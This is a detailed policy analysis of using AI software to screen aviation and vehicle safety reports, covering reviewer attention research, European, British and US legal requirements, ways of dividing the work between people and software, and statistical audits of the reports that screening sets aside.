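Participants at the Flight Safety Foundation's Brussels forum recommended showing confidence levels so that users know which outputs to check most carefully. They also warned that a badly designed interface can increase automation bias. Both points are the opinions of experienced professionals, not experimental results. Confidence levels should help with ordinary ambiguous reports, but software can still assign high confidence to a wrong output when a report describes a new kind of hazard.

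### The low-prevalence effect

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. In a 2005 study using an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

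The flagged pile in the example has a prevalence of 0.9%, almost the same as in Wolfe's harder condition. If reviewers missed 30% of the target reports in the pile, they would find 31 or 32, and overall recall would be 63%.

#### Evidence from hospitals

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half with cancer, into a hospital's regular breast screening. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed only 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during screening.

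The second reading took place in a laboratory, so prevalence was not the only difference. But the radiologists did worse in their real job, where they presumably had more reason to be careful.

#### Each kind of target has its own rarity

Even 0.9% may understate the difficulty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A regulator's 45 flagged important reports could include a dozen about engine fires and only one about a misleading chart, so reports like the last would be far rarer than 0.9%.

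#### Does it apply to reading?

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become more reluctant to say that one is present, but their ability to tell targets from other items does not change significantly. The effect was not significantly different for professionals. Its true size may be smaller than the average, because effects tended to be largest in the smallest studies.

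Reluctance to raise an alarm depends more on judgement than on eyesight, so it could plausibly affect people who read text. Some direct evidence comes from an experiment with simulated office email, in which attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the 300 messages than when they were more common.

Caruso and colleagues found that the effect was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people mostly learn that there was nothing to find. In some categorization tasks without feedback, people instead widen a category as it becomes rarer. Reviewers of safety reports seldom learn whether they were right, so they might start forwarding trivial reports instead of missing important ones. Only a test on real reviewers would show which they do.

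Not every image task produces the effect either. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) greatly reduced misses by letting people correct their previous answer, which suggests that some laboratory misses are hasty key presses. These probably don't explain the radiologists' misses, but a button for reopening the last report would be easy to add.

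#### Which remedies work?

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. The results below come mainly from the review of earlier work in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The middle column gives a rough equivalent of each method for safety reports. Nobody seems to have tested these equivalents.

| Remedy in image searches | Equivalent for reports | Result |
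|---|---|---|
| Making people wait before they answer | A minimum reading time | The effect remained |
| Showing people which areas they had not looked at | Marking unread paragraphs | No benefit |
| Filming people while they searched | Telling reviewers that someone may watch their work | People found more targets overall, but the effect remained |
| Adding a second searcher | Two reviewers per report | Mixed |
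| Asking which item looks most like a target | Choosing the most worrying report in each batch | The effect disappeared, but returned when people then had to answer yes or no |
| A burst of frequent targets, with feedback | A set of known important reports in the middle of a session | Fewer misses |
| Known targets scattered through the work | Known important reports mixed into the queue | Fewer misses, but only for the kinds included |

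Asking reviewers to choose the most worrying report is worth trying. The method is impractical at an airport, where staff would have to stop the passenger with the most suspicious bag in every group. But a regulator whose experts read 20 flagged reports a day could easily have a second person read the most worrying one. The second reader would still have to make a yes-or-no decision, but on about 250 reports a year instead of 5,043.

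*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that, of the seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms in their experiments.

Researchers tested the effect of adding known targets to a task in which students searched for a letter T among Ls. Targets appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens, and the researchers added 50 screens with known targets to every 250 ordinary ones. In a later version with two target letters, the share of ordinary targets that students found rose from 68% to 76%. But when the researchers added only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. Mixing in old reports about air bags would therefore probably help reviewers notice air bag problems, but not hazards that nobody has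 seen before.

The experiments also added so many screens with targets that a quarter of all screens contained one. To reach a quarter in the flagged pile, the regulator would have to plant about 1,600 important reports a year among the 5,043. A smaller number might work, but these experiments do not show how small it could be. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved. Planted reports may be more useful for measuring misses, which a later section covers.

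The case for shorter sessions is indirect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. It is reasonable to expect breaks or a change of task to help, but a regulator should check whether they do.

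False feedback also reduces the effect, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In earlier studies, this meant telling people they had missed targets when they had not. A regulator that did this would soon lose its reviewers' trust. The same study found that motivation helps, and that finding is easier to apply. Reviewers are more likely to stay interested if they hear what happened to the reports they passed on, and an occasional summary should avoid the problem with constant feedback.

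### Loss of skill

Reviewers read only the reports that the software selects. They see few routine bird strikes or go-arounds, so they have less chance to learn what is normal at a particular airport or for a particular aircraft, and new staff may never learn it. Without that background, reviewers do not recognise unusual details in a report.

The evidence that reviewers lose their skill is weaker than the evidence for the other problems. *Trusting the Tool* mentions recent research in which people who had fluent help from a language model felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which people performed better while working with AI but were more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone. Neither result shows that experts lose their skill over several years.

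Participants at the Brussels forum worried that expertise would gradually erode. They recommended continuous training and a mandatory human review before AI output leads to a safety action. Training is sensible, but the mandatory review would miss reports that the software sets aside, because those reports lead to no action.

Rotation is a more direct remedy. Each reviewer could spend one day a fortnight reading unsorted reports with no flags, codes or summaries. At five minutes each, that is about 90 reports a day. Nobody seems to have measured whether this preserves skill in report analysis, and the boredom that Wu and colleagues found could be a problem. A regulator can test it by having reviewers judge a set of old reports without software before the tool is introduced, and a comparable set each year afterwards. If their scores fall, the regulator will know before a software failure leaves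 them to do the work unaided.

### Can people and software together beat both?

In Skitka's first experiment, students who used an automated aid did better than people working alone, but only about as well as the aid itself. The students were right on 88.7% of events, and the aid was right on 88%. To do clearly better than the aid, they would have had to catch more of its 12 mistakes without adding new ones.

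Beck and colleagues note that human review of suggested labels can be more accurate than AI alone and cheaper than manual work. That is plausible for coding, where the reviewer sees every report and can correct any label. For screening, whether review improves accuracy depends on what the regulator measures. Suppose the reviewers in the example recognise 90% of the important flagged reports and wrongly keep 5% of the false alarms. They pass on about 290 reports, of which 40 or 41 are important, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 14%. A team can act on 290 reports but not on the original 5,043. However, the reviewers have also discarded four or five important reports that the software had found, in addition to the five it missed.

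## Deciding which tasks people must keep

A regulator cannot divide the work between people and software on accuracy alone, because the law assigns some of it to the regulator. It should establish the legal minimum before comparing costs, since that minimum may rule out the cheapest options.

### What European aviation law requires

Article 7 of Regulation 376/2014 requires every stored occurrence report to include a safety risk classification. The competent authority (the body a country designates to handle these reports, or EASA for the companies it oversees) must review that classification, amend it if necessary and endorse it. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), which combines the regulation, its implementing rules and the European Commission's guidance, contains no exception for routine reports.

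Part of this work is already mechanical. If a company has scored an event with the standard ARMS matrix or given it an overall RAT score, the authority must use a fixed procedure to convert the score. The severity letter then comes from two fields, the occurrence category and the aircraft's mass group, so a wrong category can produce a wrong letter without anyone exercising judgement. The authority must still review the converted result and consider whether it is right.

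Article 7 also requires companies and authorities to check data quality, notably by comparing the information first collected with the report finally stored. This check matters for machine-written summaries, but only someone who has the original narrative can do it. In the earlier flap example, the airline had that narrative.

The authority must monitor what companies do about the risks they find, but it need not investigate every report in detail. The Commission's guidance accepts that an authority may close some reports "on receipt" after a preliminary assessment. It should look at them again if the company sends a follow-up, or if new information, such as another report of the same event, casts doubt on that assessment. A company that identifies a risk has 30 days to send its preliminary analysis and, in principle, three months to send the final one. The most useful information may therefore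 arrive weeks after closure, so software that closes reports needs a reliable way to reopen them. The guidance dates from 2015 and is not binding, so it is weak support for closing reports by machine.

### Can an authority approve proposals in batches?

Suppose software proposes risk classes for 500 reports, and an official selects them all and clicks "endorse". The regulation does not define "review", and it can reasonably be argued that this meets the requirement. The duty falls on the authority as an institution, and institutions use tools to do their work. Companies and EASA must designate "one or more persons" to handle reports, but a national authority only has to establish "a mechanism". The compulsory conversion procedure also shows that lawmakers accepted some calculation without judgement.

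The better reading is that the official in this example, who endorsed 500 classifications with one click and reviewed none of them, has not met the duty. An authority can amend a class "if necessary" only if it has some way to find out when a change is necessary.

A more careful batch process would be easier to defend. In this process, the software scores each event from the original narrative without seeing the company's class. People examine every disagreement between the two and a random sample of the agreements, and an official then endorses the rest together. This does check the company's class against a second assessment, although the check is worth little if the company used the same software. It is unclear from the regulation whether this process is sufficient, so an authority should get legal advice before relying on it.

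The authority should also record what it compared, how many classes it changed and who endorsed each batch. If 10,000 proposals are approved without any changes, the review is probably not working, given how often people and software misclassify reports. Starting in March 2026, each country has to report to the Commission and EASA every five years on its use of the risk scheme, and that report would be a sensible place to disclose batch approval.

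### Is a screening tool high-risk under the EU AI Act?

A system that only sorts safety reports for a regulator is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, which attaches extra duties, including human oversight, to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs outside assessment under the sector laws in Annex I.

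Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic but does not mention aviation or rail. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented" and that do not directly protect the infrastructure. They also limit the road traffic entry to road authorities and operators of intelligent transport systems that a country has formally identified as critical. An agency that reads complaints about car defects does not manage traffic. AI built into aircraft or trains may be high-risk under the product laws, but a tool in a regulator's database is not part of an aircraft or a train.

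Some systems are harder to classify, such as software that a road authority uses to read reports of damaged bridges and decide which ones to inspect. The draft treats a system as a safety component if it detects a need for maintenance and skipping that maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. But the draft excludes predictive maintenance that is only one precaution among several. A road authority using such software should get advice on its particular system.

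Amendments that came into force in July 2026 exclude systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of service efficiency, automation and similar functions. They also provide that a system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, according to the official text on EUR-Lex. Someone could argue that losing a report about a faulty flap is such a failure, but the screening tool would still need to belong to one of the products or kinds of infrastructure the Act covers.

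Adding a human reviewer would not change the answer. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not prevent a high-risk classification because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. If an airline used the same software to judge the performance of individual crew members, that new purpose could bring the software under Annex III's entry on employment. The airline would also be misusing reports that the law reserves for safety.

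The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027 and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Annex III systems on the market before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026 (Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*), so an authority should check the final wording before recording its conclusion.

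### Is it high-impact under the American memorandum?

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs how US federal agencies use AI. It classes a use as high-impact if the output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include human health and safety, and public safety (*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*). The memorandum's examples of high-impact uses include safety functions for critical infrastructure (IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*).

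The term "principal basis" is difficult to interpret. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, has interpreted it for recruitment in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Under this interpretation, AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The official's own review has to justify the decision, so human oversight alone is not enough.

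This reasoning leads to different answers for different parts of a screening system. If an expert reads a flagged complaint and decides to open an investigation, the decision rests on the expert's reading, but if software sets a complaint aside unread, its score is the only basis for doing nothing. Leaving a single complaint unread nearly always has no significant effect, since most complaints call for no action. Leaving the whole pile unread does have one, because in the running example the pile contains five important reports. An agency that lets software set reports aside unread should therefore treat the use as high-impact. There is a good case that software falls outside the definition if it only proposes codes and people in the office read everything.

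The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) explains who would classify report screening, but does not classify it itself. The agency that wants the tool makes an initial assessment, and the department's chief data and AI officer makes the decision. If the use may be high-impact, the officer first consults a committee of safety, security, privacy and civil rights experts. The agency can appeal the decision to the department's AI governance board.

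Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* says that a high-impact use needs testing before deployment. The department also requires an impact assessment, a plan for reducing risks and a fallback that does not depend on AI. The chief officer can waive some practices if they would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The memorandum gave agencies a year, ending in April 2026, to put its minimum practices in place.

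The fallback affects staffing. In the example, reading 5,043 flagged reports at three minutes each takes about one hour per working day. If the department suspended the software, reading all the incoming reports would take 20 hours a day. A team staffed for one hour of reading a day could not keep up, so the agency would need trained people from other offices or a plan for which reports to read first.

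### What applies in Britain

Britain kept the duty to review and endorse risk classifications when it left the EU, but the wording is untidy. As it stood in January 2024, the British text of *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) still gives the duty to "the competent authority of the Member State or the Agency" and mentions a common European scheme, while the next part of the same article requires the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to develop its own scheme. The sensible reading is that the CAA must do the reviewing.

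Public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard to publish descriptions of software that significantly influences decisions affecting the public. The standard is compulsory for central government departments and some of their associated bodies. The CAA is a public corporation, so it should confirm whether the requirement covers it. Publishing a record voluntarily would take little effort and would let pilots and engineers see what happens to their reports.

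The other rule, rewritten for Britain by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, covers significant decisions that rely on personal data and have no meaningful human involvement. The person affected must be told about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Closing a bird-strike report is not normally a decision about a person, but suspending a pilot's licence because of a report would be. No regulator should let screening software make that decision.

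The UK Civil Aviation Authority's AI strategy commits it to the standards it expects of industry. The CAA should therefore not close safety reports by machine without evidence of what the machine missed if it would not let an airline do so.

### Five ways to divide the reading

These rules leave a regulator much freedom. The table compares five arrangements using the earlier example of 100,000 reports a year, 50 of them important. It assumes that the software finds 90% of the important reports, and that software and human readers each wrongly flag 5% of the unimportant reports they screen. Human readers miss either 10% of the important reports they read or, as in the baggage experiment with rare targets, 30%. The table also assumes that people and software make their mistakes independently and that each report takes a person three minutes to read.

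| Arrangement | Reading time per year | Important reports passed on if readers miss 10% | If readers miss 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading: people read everything and software only codes | 5,000 hours | 45 | 35 |
| Ordered reading: software sets the order and people read everything | 5,000 hours | 45 | 35 |
| Independent screening: people and software each screen everything, and either can escalate | 5,000 hours | 49–50 | 48–49 |
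| Selective reading: people read only flagged or uncertain reports | 252 hours, plus the uncertain ones | 40–41 | 31–32 |
| Automatic closure: software closes everything it does not flag | 252 hours | 40–41 | 31–32 |

The comparison is not quite fair, because the arrangements pass on very different numbers of reports. Full reading sends about 5,043 to the next stage and independent screening about 9,800, while selective reading sends only 290. Suppose a second expert, who also misses 10% of important reports, cuts down the two larger piles. This takes another 252 hours after full reading and 490 after independent screening. It leaves 40 or 41 important reports after full reading, the same as selective reading, and 44 or 45 after independent screening.

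So the 4,748 extra hours that full reading takes are worthwhile only if people recognise important reports that the software cannot. People may well do this for new hazards, but a regulator should measure whether they do.

#### Full reading

When people read every report in full, no narrative goes unseen and the readers stay in practice. At three minutes each, 100,000 reports would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs, which many regulators could afford. EASA's 18,000 reports in 2024 would take 900 hours at that pace, and the 62,215 that Britain's CAA received in 2025 would take about 3,100.

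However, an ordinary reader needs almost two of the three minutes just to read a 400-word narrative, which leaves little time to think and none to look for related reports. Allowing ten minutes per report would raise the total to nearly 16,700 hours, or about ten jobs. Readers can also miss a hazard when the evidence for it is spread across reports assigned to different people. To limit anchoring, the screen should show the narrative before the software's codes.

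#### Ordered reading

If a regulator has a four-week backlog, machine screening can get an urgent report to an expert on the day it arrives. A wrong score delays a report but does not remove it from the queue.

The danger is that reviewers will miss an important report among those the software ranks lowest. Only about one in 19,000 of these is important, so a reader would see one at most five times a year and might reasonably start to skim. Staff shortages make this worse. If 400 reports arrive each day and the team can read 350, new reports keep moving ahead of the same low-ranked ones, and about 12,500 a year go unread. The ranking then determines which reports are read as well as their order, without anyone having decided that it should. A time limit prevents this by requiring every report to be read within, say, ten working days, whatever its score.

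People can also choose the order of reports without software. EASA began processing reports in groups, one organisation at a time, which Powel calls "surprisingly effective" for speeding up the work. Grouping might also help a reviewer spot an organisation's recurring problem.

#### Independent screening

Independent screening is the safest of the five, and it depends least on how good the readers are. If readers miss 30% of important reports instead of 10%, full reading misses ten more reports, but independent screening misses only one more, because the software catches most of what the readers overlook. It fails when a report is hard for both the readers and the software, such as one that describes a new hazard in bland words. It also stops working if readers can see the software's flags before they decide.

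Having both people and software screen every report takes a lot of staff time, since people read everything and then have to deal with nearly twice as many escalated reports. But the regulator learns which important reports only the people caught and which only the software caught. Even six months of this would give it a much better basis for choosing a permanent arrangement than a supplier's test results. A regulator with too many reports could do this for a few kinds of report, or for one randomly chosen week in each month.

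#### Selective reading

Selective reading cuts the workload by 95%, and experts can use some of the time saved to examine the flagged reports more thoroughly. Spending 15 minutes on each flagged report instead of three would take about 1,260 hours, a quarter of the time needed for full reading. An expert could use the extra time to search for similar events or contact the reporter.

If people read only the reports that the software flags, they miss everything it does not flag. Sending them the reports it classifies with low confidence as well should help with ambiguous cases, but much less with unfamiliar hazards, because the software can misclassify those with high confidence. If it passed on another 5,000 low-confidence reports, the reading would take roughly 500 hours.

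#### Automatic closure

If software closes all 94,957 unflagged reports, people spend the same 252 hours reading as they do under selective reading. Closing them saves some clerical work but makes mistakes harder to correct. An unread report that stays open can still turn up in a search of open cases or attract attention when a follow-up arrives, while a closed one may do neither, depending on how the database works.

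A narrower version of the idea is stronger. The regulator defines a routine class by facts, such as bird strikes with no damage, no injury and no change to the flight, and people read everything else. If that class contained 30,000 of the 100,000 reports, reading the rest would take 3,500 hours. The saving is smaller, at 1,500 hours, but the regulator can explain exactly which reports nobody reads. It must still check that each report's narrative agrees with its tick boxes, since a reporter might tick "no damage" and then mention an engine vibration.

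Independent screening is the best starting point for a regulator of this size. The regulator can later switch to selective reading for the kinds of report where it finds that human readers add nothing.

### Which tasks need a person?

People may need to keep a task, whether reading reports or something else, because they do it more accurately than software, because somebody has to answer for the result, or because reporters will otherwise stop reporting. Better software could remove the first reason. Accountability requires a named official with the time and power to disagree with the software, and reporters' trust depends on what they can see.

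#### Setting the rules

Officials should decide what counts as an important report, because they are accountable for that decision. It depends on what the regulator exists to prevent and how much risk it will accept, so there is no correct answer for software to find. A language model can help by finding borderline cases for officials to debate. The officials should then publish their definition so that people who file reports know what the regulator is looking for.

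A named official should also set the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold raised recall from 90% to 94% and doubled the share of unimportant reports that the software flags. Experts would spend 250 more hours a year reading about 5,000 more reports, and the software would flag two additional important ones, or one for every 125 hours of reading. Software can calculate that figure more reliably than a person, but someone with authority over the budget has to decide whether finding the extra reports justifies the time, and sign the decision.

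#### Reading severe and unfamiliar reports

For now, people should read reports that fall into rare categories or describe new hazards, because software may classify them less accurately. In published tests, software did worst on some rare categories, and the tests provide little evidence of how it handles new hazards. An experienced reader may also know things that no report mentions, such as that an airport changed its taxiway signs last month.

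The software's own confidence is a poor guide to which reports are unfamiliar, so simple rules are a useful addition. People could read every report about an aircraft type, car model or signalling system in its first year of service, and every report of a fire or a serious injury, whatever risk class the software proposes.

Reporters can help too. A form could ask them, "Have you seen this happen before?" and "Is there anything about this event that the categories don't cover?" A pilot or mechanic knows these answers better than the regulator's staff or its software. The Flight Safety Foundation report on the 2026 Safety Forum also suggests that AI could prompt reporters for relevant details while they write, as long as they can change or reject what it proposes.

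#### Connecting reports

Software should do most of the searching, because 100,000 reports can be paired in about five billion ways and no team can hold more than a tiny fraction of those pairs in mind. People are still needed to judge what a connection means. Five complaints about stalled engines in one car model might share a cause, or there might be five only because the model is popular.

That judgement often depends on evidence from outside the database, as it did when the Wisconsin trooper linked the ignition switch to the air bags. A good tool would let an investigator take such a suspicion and search every narrative in minutes, regardless of how the reports were coded. Accuracy is the reason to keep a person on this task, and it is also a reason to have that person work with the tool.

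#### Talking to the reporter

A phone call can produce facts that the form did not cover, and an expert can follow up an unexpected answer. The call also shows the reporter that somebody has read the report. Trust matters most in this task because nobody has to file a voluntary report. A mechanic who admits a mistake may say more to a person who understands the job than to an automated questionnaire. This is plausible but unproven, and a regulator could learn a lot by asking its own reporters what they would prefer.

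European law bars authorities from recording reporters' names or other personal details in their databases, so an expert with a question will often have to go through the company to reach the reporter. The company's safety staff then become the human contact, and the authority should check that they pass its questions on and return the full answers.

Calling everyone who files a report is impractical, because 100,000 ten-minute calls would take more than 16,000 hours. Automatic prompts can collect missing facts such as an aircraft's registration, so reviewers can reserve calls for severe or puzzling reports.

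The Safety Forum's participants worried about a different threat to trust, that staff may see AI analysis as surveillance. A clear limit on how the regulator and the employer may use the reports eases that fear, but having a person read them does not remove it. European law already forbids using the reports to assign blame.

#### Closing a case

The main reason to keep a person responsible for closing reports is accountability. In severe or disputed cases, a named official should close the report and give a reason. Software can write a fluent reason for every closure, which would fill the blank fields that auditors found at NHTSA, but it would not show that anyone had considered the case. For a narrow class of routine reports, the official can instead approve the rule that closes them and answer for its results.

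The need to keep reporters' trust also limits how much can be automated. A reporter who receives a closure notice two seconds after submitting a long narrative will probably conclude that nobody read it. The notice should make clear that no person has read the report. It could explain that software sorted the report, that the report will stay searchable, and how to ask for a person to look at it.

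#### Deciding on action

Ordering a recall, closing a helicopter route or grounding an aircraft type affects people's safety, property and jobs. An official has to make these decisions, explain them and defend them if a company objects. The same applies to decisions not to act. The OPM test for hiring is a good standard for both. Under that test, the official should examine the evidence and reasoning well enough to justify the decision without pointing to the software's recommendation.

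People can still make the wrong decision, as the NHTSA panel did in 2007 when it declined to investigate the Cobalt. Software could help such a panel by setting out the strongest case for investigating, with links to the original complaints. The panel would then have to answer that case in writing before declining.

### Should software only support people, or also decide?

The roughly 240 aviation professionals at the Safety Forum in Brussels consistently rejected AI as a decision-maker in safety management. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the continuing role of people as perhaps the event's clearest consensus, although its report is a discussion paper and does not formally represent the views of the organisations that took part.

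Their view has a solid practical basis. Safety decisions depend on context that the data may lack, and somebody who must answer for a decision has a reason to look for its weaknesses. If AI is added to existing safeguards without replacing them, those safeguards still work when the software fails. The participants recommended running AI alongside existing methods, comparing the results, and relying on it more only after it has performed well. They also warned that AI does not make up for unclear responsibilities or an inability to act on reported problems, and NHTSA's long queue of unresolved defects supports this warning.

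"Support, not decide" is hard to apply to screening, though. The same report expresses the hope that AI will reduce "unnecessary manual screening". If software determines which screening is unnecessary, it has already made a decision about the safety reports it excludes from manual screening, even if the organisation calls this support.

The first argument for more automation is the growth in reporting. If the number of reports doubles from 100,000 to 200,000 and the team stays the same size, the time available for each report falls from three minutes to 90 seconds, which is less than it takes to read a typical narrative. A regulator that still required people to read the reports would have staff looking at them without understanding them, much like NHTSA's single screener in 2014. Powel argues that regulators need a "step-change" and should redesign the whole process, because today's tools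 mostly imitate what staff already do. The UK Civil Aviation Authority also recognises that not exploring AI may itself create risks.

Human review is also uneven, as the coding errors in the French and American databases show. Software is more consistent, and it can reread the entire archive whenever a new hazard becomes known. People would need another 5,000 hours to reread each year of old reports, so in practice nobody does it.

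The strongest argument against giving people the final decision is that software could eventually outperform them. Models are improving quickly, and most of the published tests used models much weaker than those now available. If software eventually finds 99% of important reports and tired readers find 70%, letting those readers overrule it would cause accidents that the software could have helped to prevent. Requiring a signature on every item could also make things worse, since an official who signs 400 closures a day takes responsibility for reports they haven't examined.

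The volume of reports is a stronger reason to automate coding than to automate reading. Powel describes filling in mandatory fields and classifying risk as the labour-intensive work, and software can take over much of that while people continue to read the narratives. The time saved does not automatically go into expert analysis. At EASA, fees and charges pay for coding, while a public subsidy pays for distributing reports to experts and analysing the data, so managers also have to move money from coding to analysis.

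Nobody has shown that current software finds important reports reliably enough to close a broad range of reports alone, or that human readers do better. A permanent ban on automated closure would therefore be as hard to justify as adopting it now. The regulator can instead write down, for each routine class of reports, how many missed reports it would tolerate, what evidence would persuade it to let software close that class, and what result would make it hand the work back to people.

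## Checking the reports that were set aside

Somebody has to read set-aside reports to find out what screening missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that checking only the flagged reports, however carefully, cannot put a limit on the number of misses, because the checkers would find the same things whether none or all of the set-aside reports were important.

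In the running example, software sets aside 94,957 of 100,000 reports a year. Five of those are important, but the regulator does not know that.

### The rule of three

The simplest check is to draw set-aside reports at random and have experts read them. Suppose they read n reports and find nothing important. If a share p of the pile is important, the chance of drawing n unimportant reports in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

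(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n reports contain no misses, the miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the rate were higher, a sample with no misses would occur less than 5% of the time.

If a sample of 1,000 set-aside reports contains no important ones, up to 0.3% of the 94,957 set aside could still be important, which is about 285 reports. The software found 45 important reports, so its recall could be as low as 45 out of 330, or 14%.

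| Set-aside reports read, none important | Misses that could remain | Lowest plausible recall | Reading time at 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 950 | 5% | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 285 | 14% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 95 | 32% | 150 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 | 62% | 500 hours |
| 42,800 | 4 | 92% | 2,140 hours |

The same method works much better when relevant items are common. In a worked example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, software sets aside 70,000 of 100,000 sentences. A sample of 300 of these contains no relevant sentences, so the software could have missed up to 853. But the sentences it flagged include at least 4,983 relevant ones, so recall is at least 85%. A safety regulator with 45 known important reports can conclude almost nothing from a sample of that size.

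A clean sample is also likely whether the software is good or bad. If the pile contains five misses, a random sample of 1,000 reports will include none of them 95% of the time. If the software broke down and flagged nothing all year, the sample would still be clean about 60% of the time. If the sample included one of the five misses, scaling up to the whole pile would give an estimate of 95, which is 19 times the true number.

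The regulator can learn more from the same reading by also counting milder errors, such as reports that an expert should have seen even though they called for no action. If 2,000 set-aside reports fit that description, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 21, and a sharp rise in that number would be easy to notice. Readers will also find blank narratives and garbled files. A sample of GM's field reports could have exposed NHTSA's problem with .docx files within weeks.

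### Ruling out five or more misses

Suppose the regulator wants 95% confidence that fewer than five important reports remain in the pile. If auditors read a fraction f of it, each important report has a 1 − f chance of being missed, and the chance of missing all of five such reports is about (1 − f)^5. Setting this to 0.05 gives f ≈ 0.45, so the auditors must read 45% of the pile, or about 42,800 reports, and find no important ones. In the example, they would probably find two or three of the five, and the software would rightly fail the check.

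Choosing reports more cleverly would not avoid a large audit. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a minimum for any audit that has to work wherever the misses are, even one that chooses each report based on the last. For this pile, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, the minimum averages about 17,000 reports. Random sampling can expose a gross failure that loses hundreds of reports, but it cannot certify a search for very rare ones without more review than most regulators would undertake.

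These calculations assume that auditors recognise every important report they read. If they recognise only 70%, the limit must be divided by 0.7, which raises it from 285 possible misses to about 407. This correction matters here because people are more likely to miss things that are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect.

The regulator also has to finalize the software, the threshold and the audit method before anyone reads the sample. If staff use the misses they find to improve the software, they need a fresh sample to test the new version.

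### Sampling some groups more heavily

Misses are probably more common just below the threshold, and in small or new categories where the software had few examples to learn from. Auditors can sample these groups more heavily, as long as they then weight the results to match each group's share of all the reports set aside.

Suppose 4,000 set-aside reports scored just below the threshold, 2,000 belong to small or new categories, and 88,957 make up the rest.

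| Group | Reports | Read | Each one read stands for | Important reports found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Small or new categories | 2,000 | 500 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The rest | 88,957 | 500 | 178 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted estimate is four missed reports. Without the weights, scaling one find in 2,000 up to all the reports set aside would give 47.

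Sampling more heavily where misses seem likely finds more of them per hour if that guess is right, but it does little to lower the upper limit on the total. By the rule of three, finding no misses in the 500 reports sampled from the last group still leaves room for more than 530 there. The true limit is higher still, because the 5% risk of error has to cover all three groups. A new hazard described in familiar words may also score far below the threshold. Some of the sample should therefore always come from the pile as a whole.

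### Reports that reviewers rejected

Lawyers have argued about samples like these for years. In an American lawsuit, each side must search its own files for relevant documents and hand them over. Software ranks the documents, and people read from the top. When they stop, they often read a sample of the unread documents, called an elusion sample.

A popular size for this sample is 2,399 documents, which is enough to estimate the miss rate to within two percentage points. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number. Two percentage points of 94,957 safety reports is about 1,900 reports, and a margin that wide makes the estimate useless here. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that samples of 385 or even 2,400 may identify a major failure but cannot guarantee success. They also insist that the sample's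 reviewers must not know how anyone coded the documents before. An auditor who knows that every report in the sample was set aside has a reason to expect to find nothing relevant.

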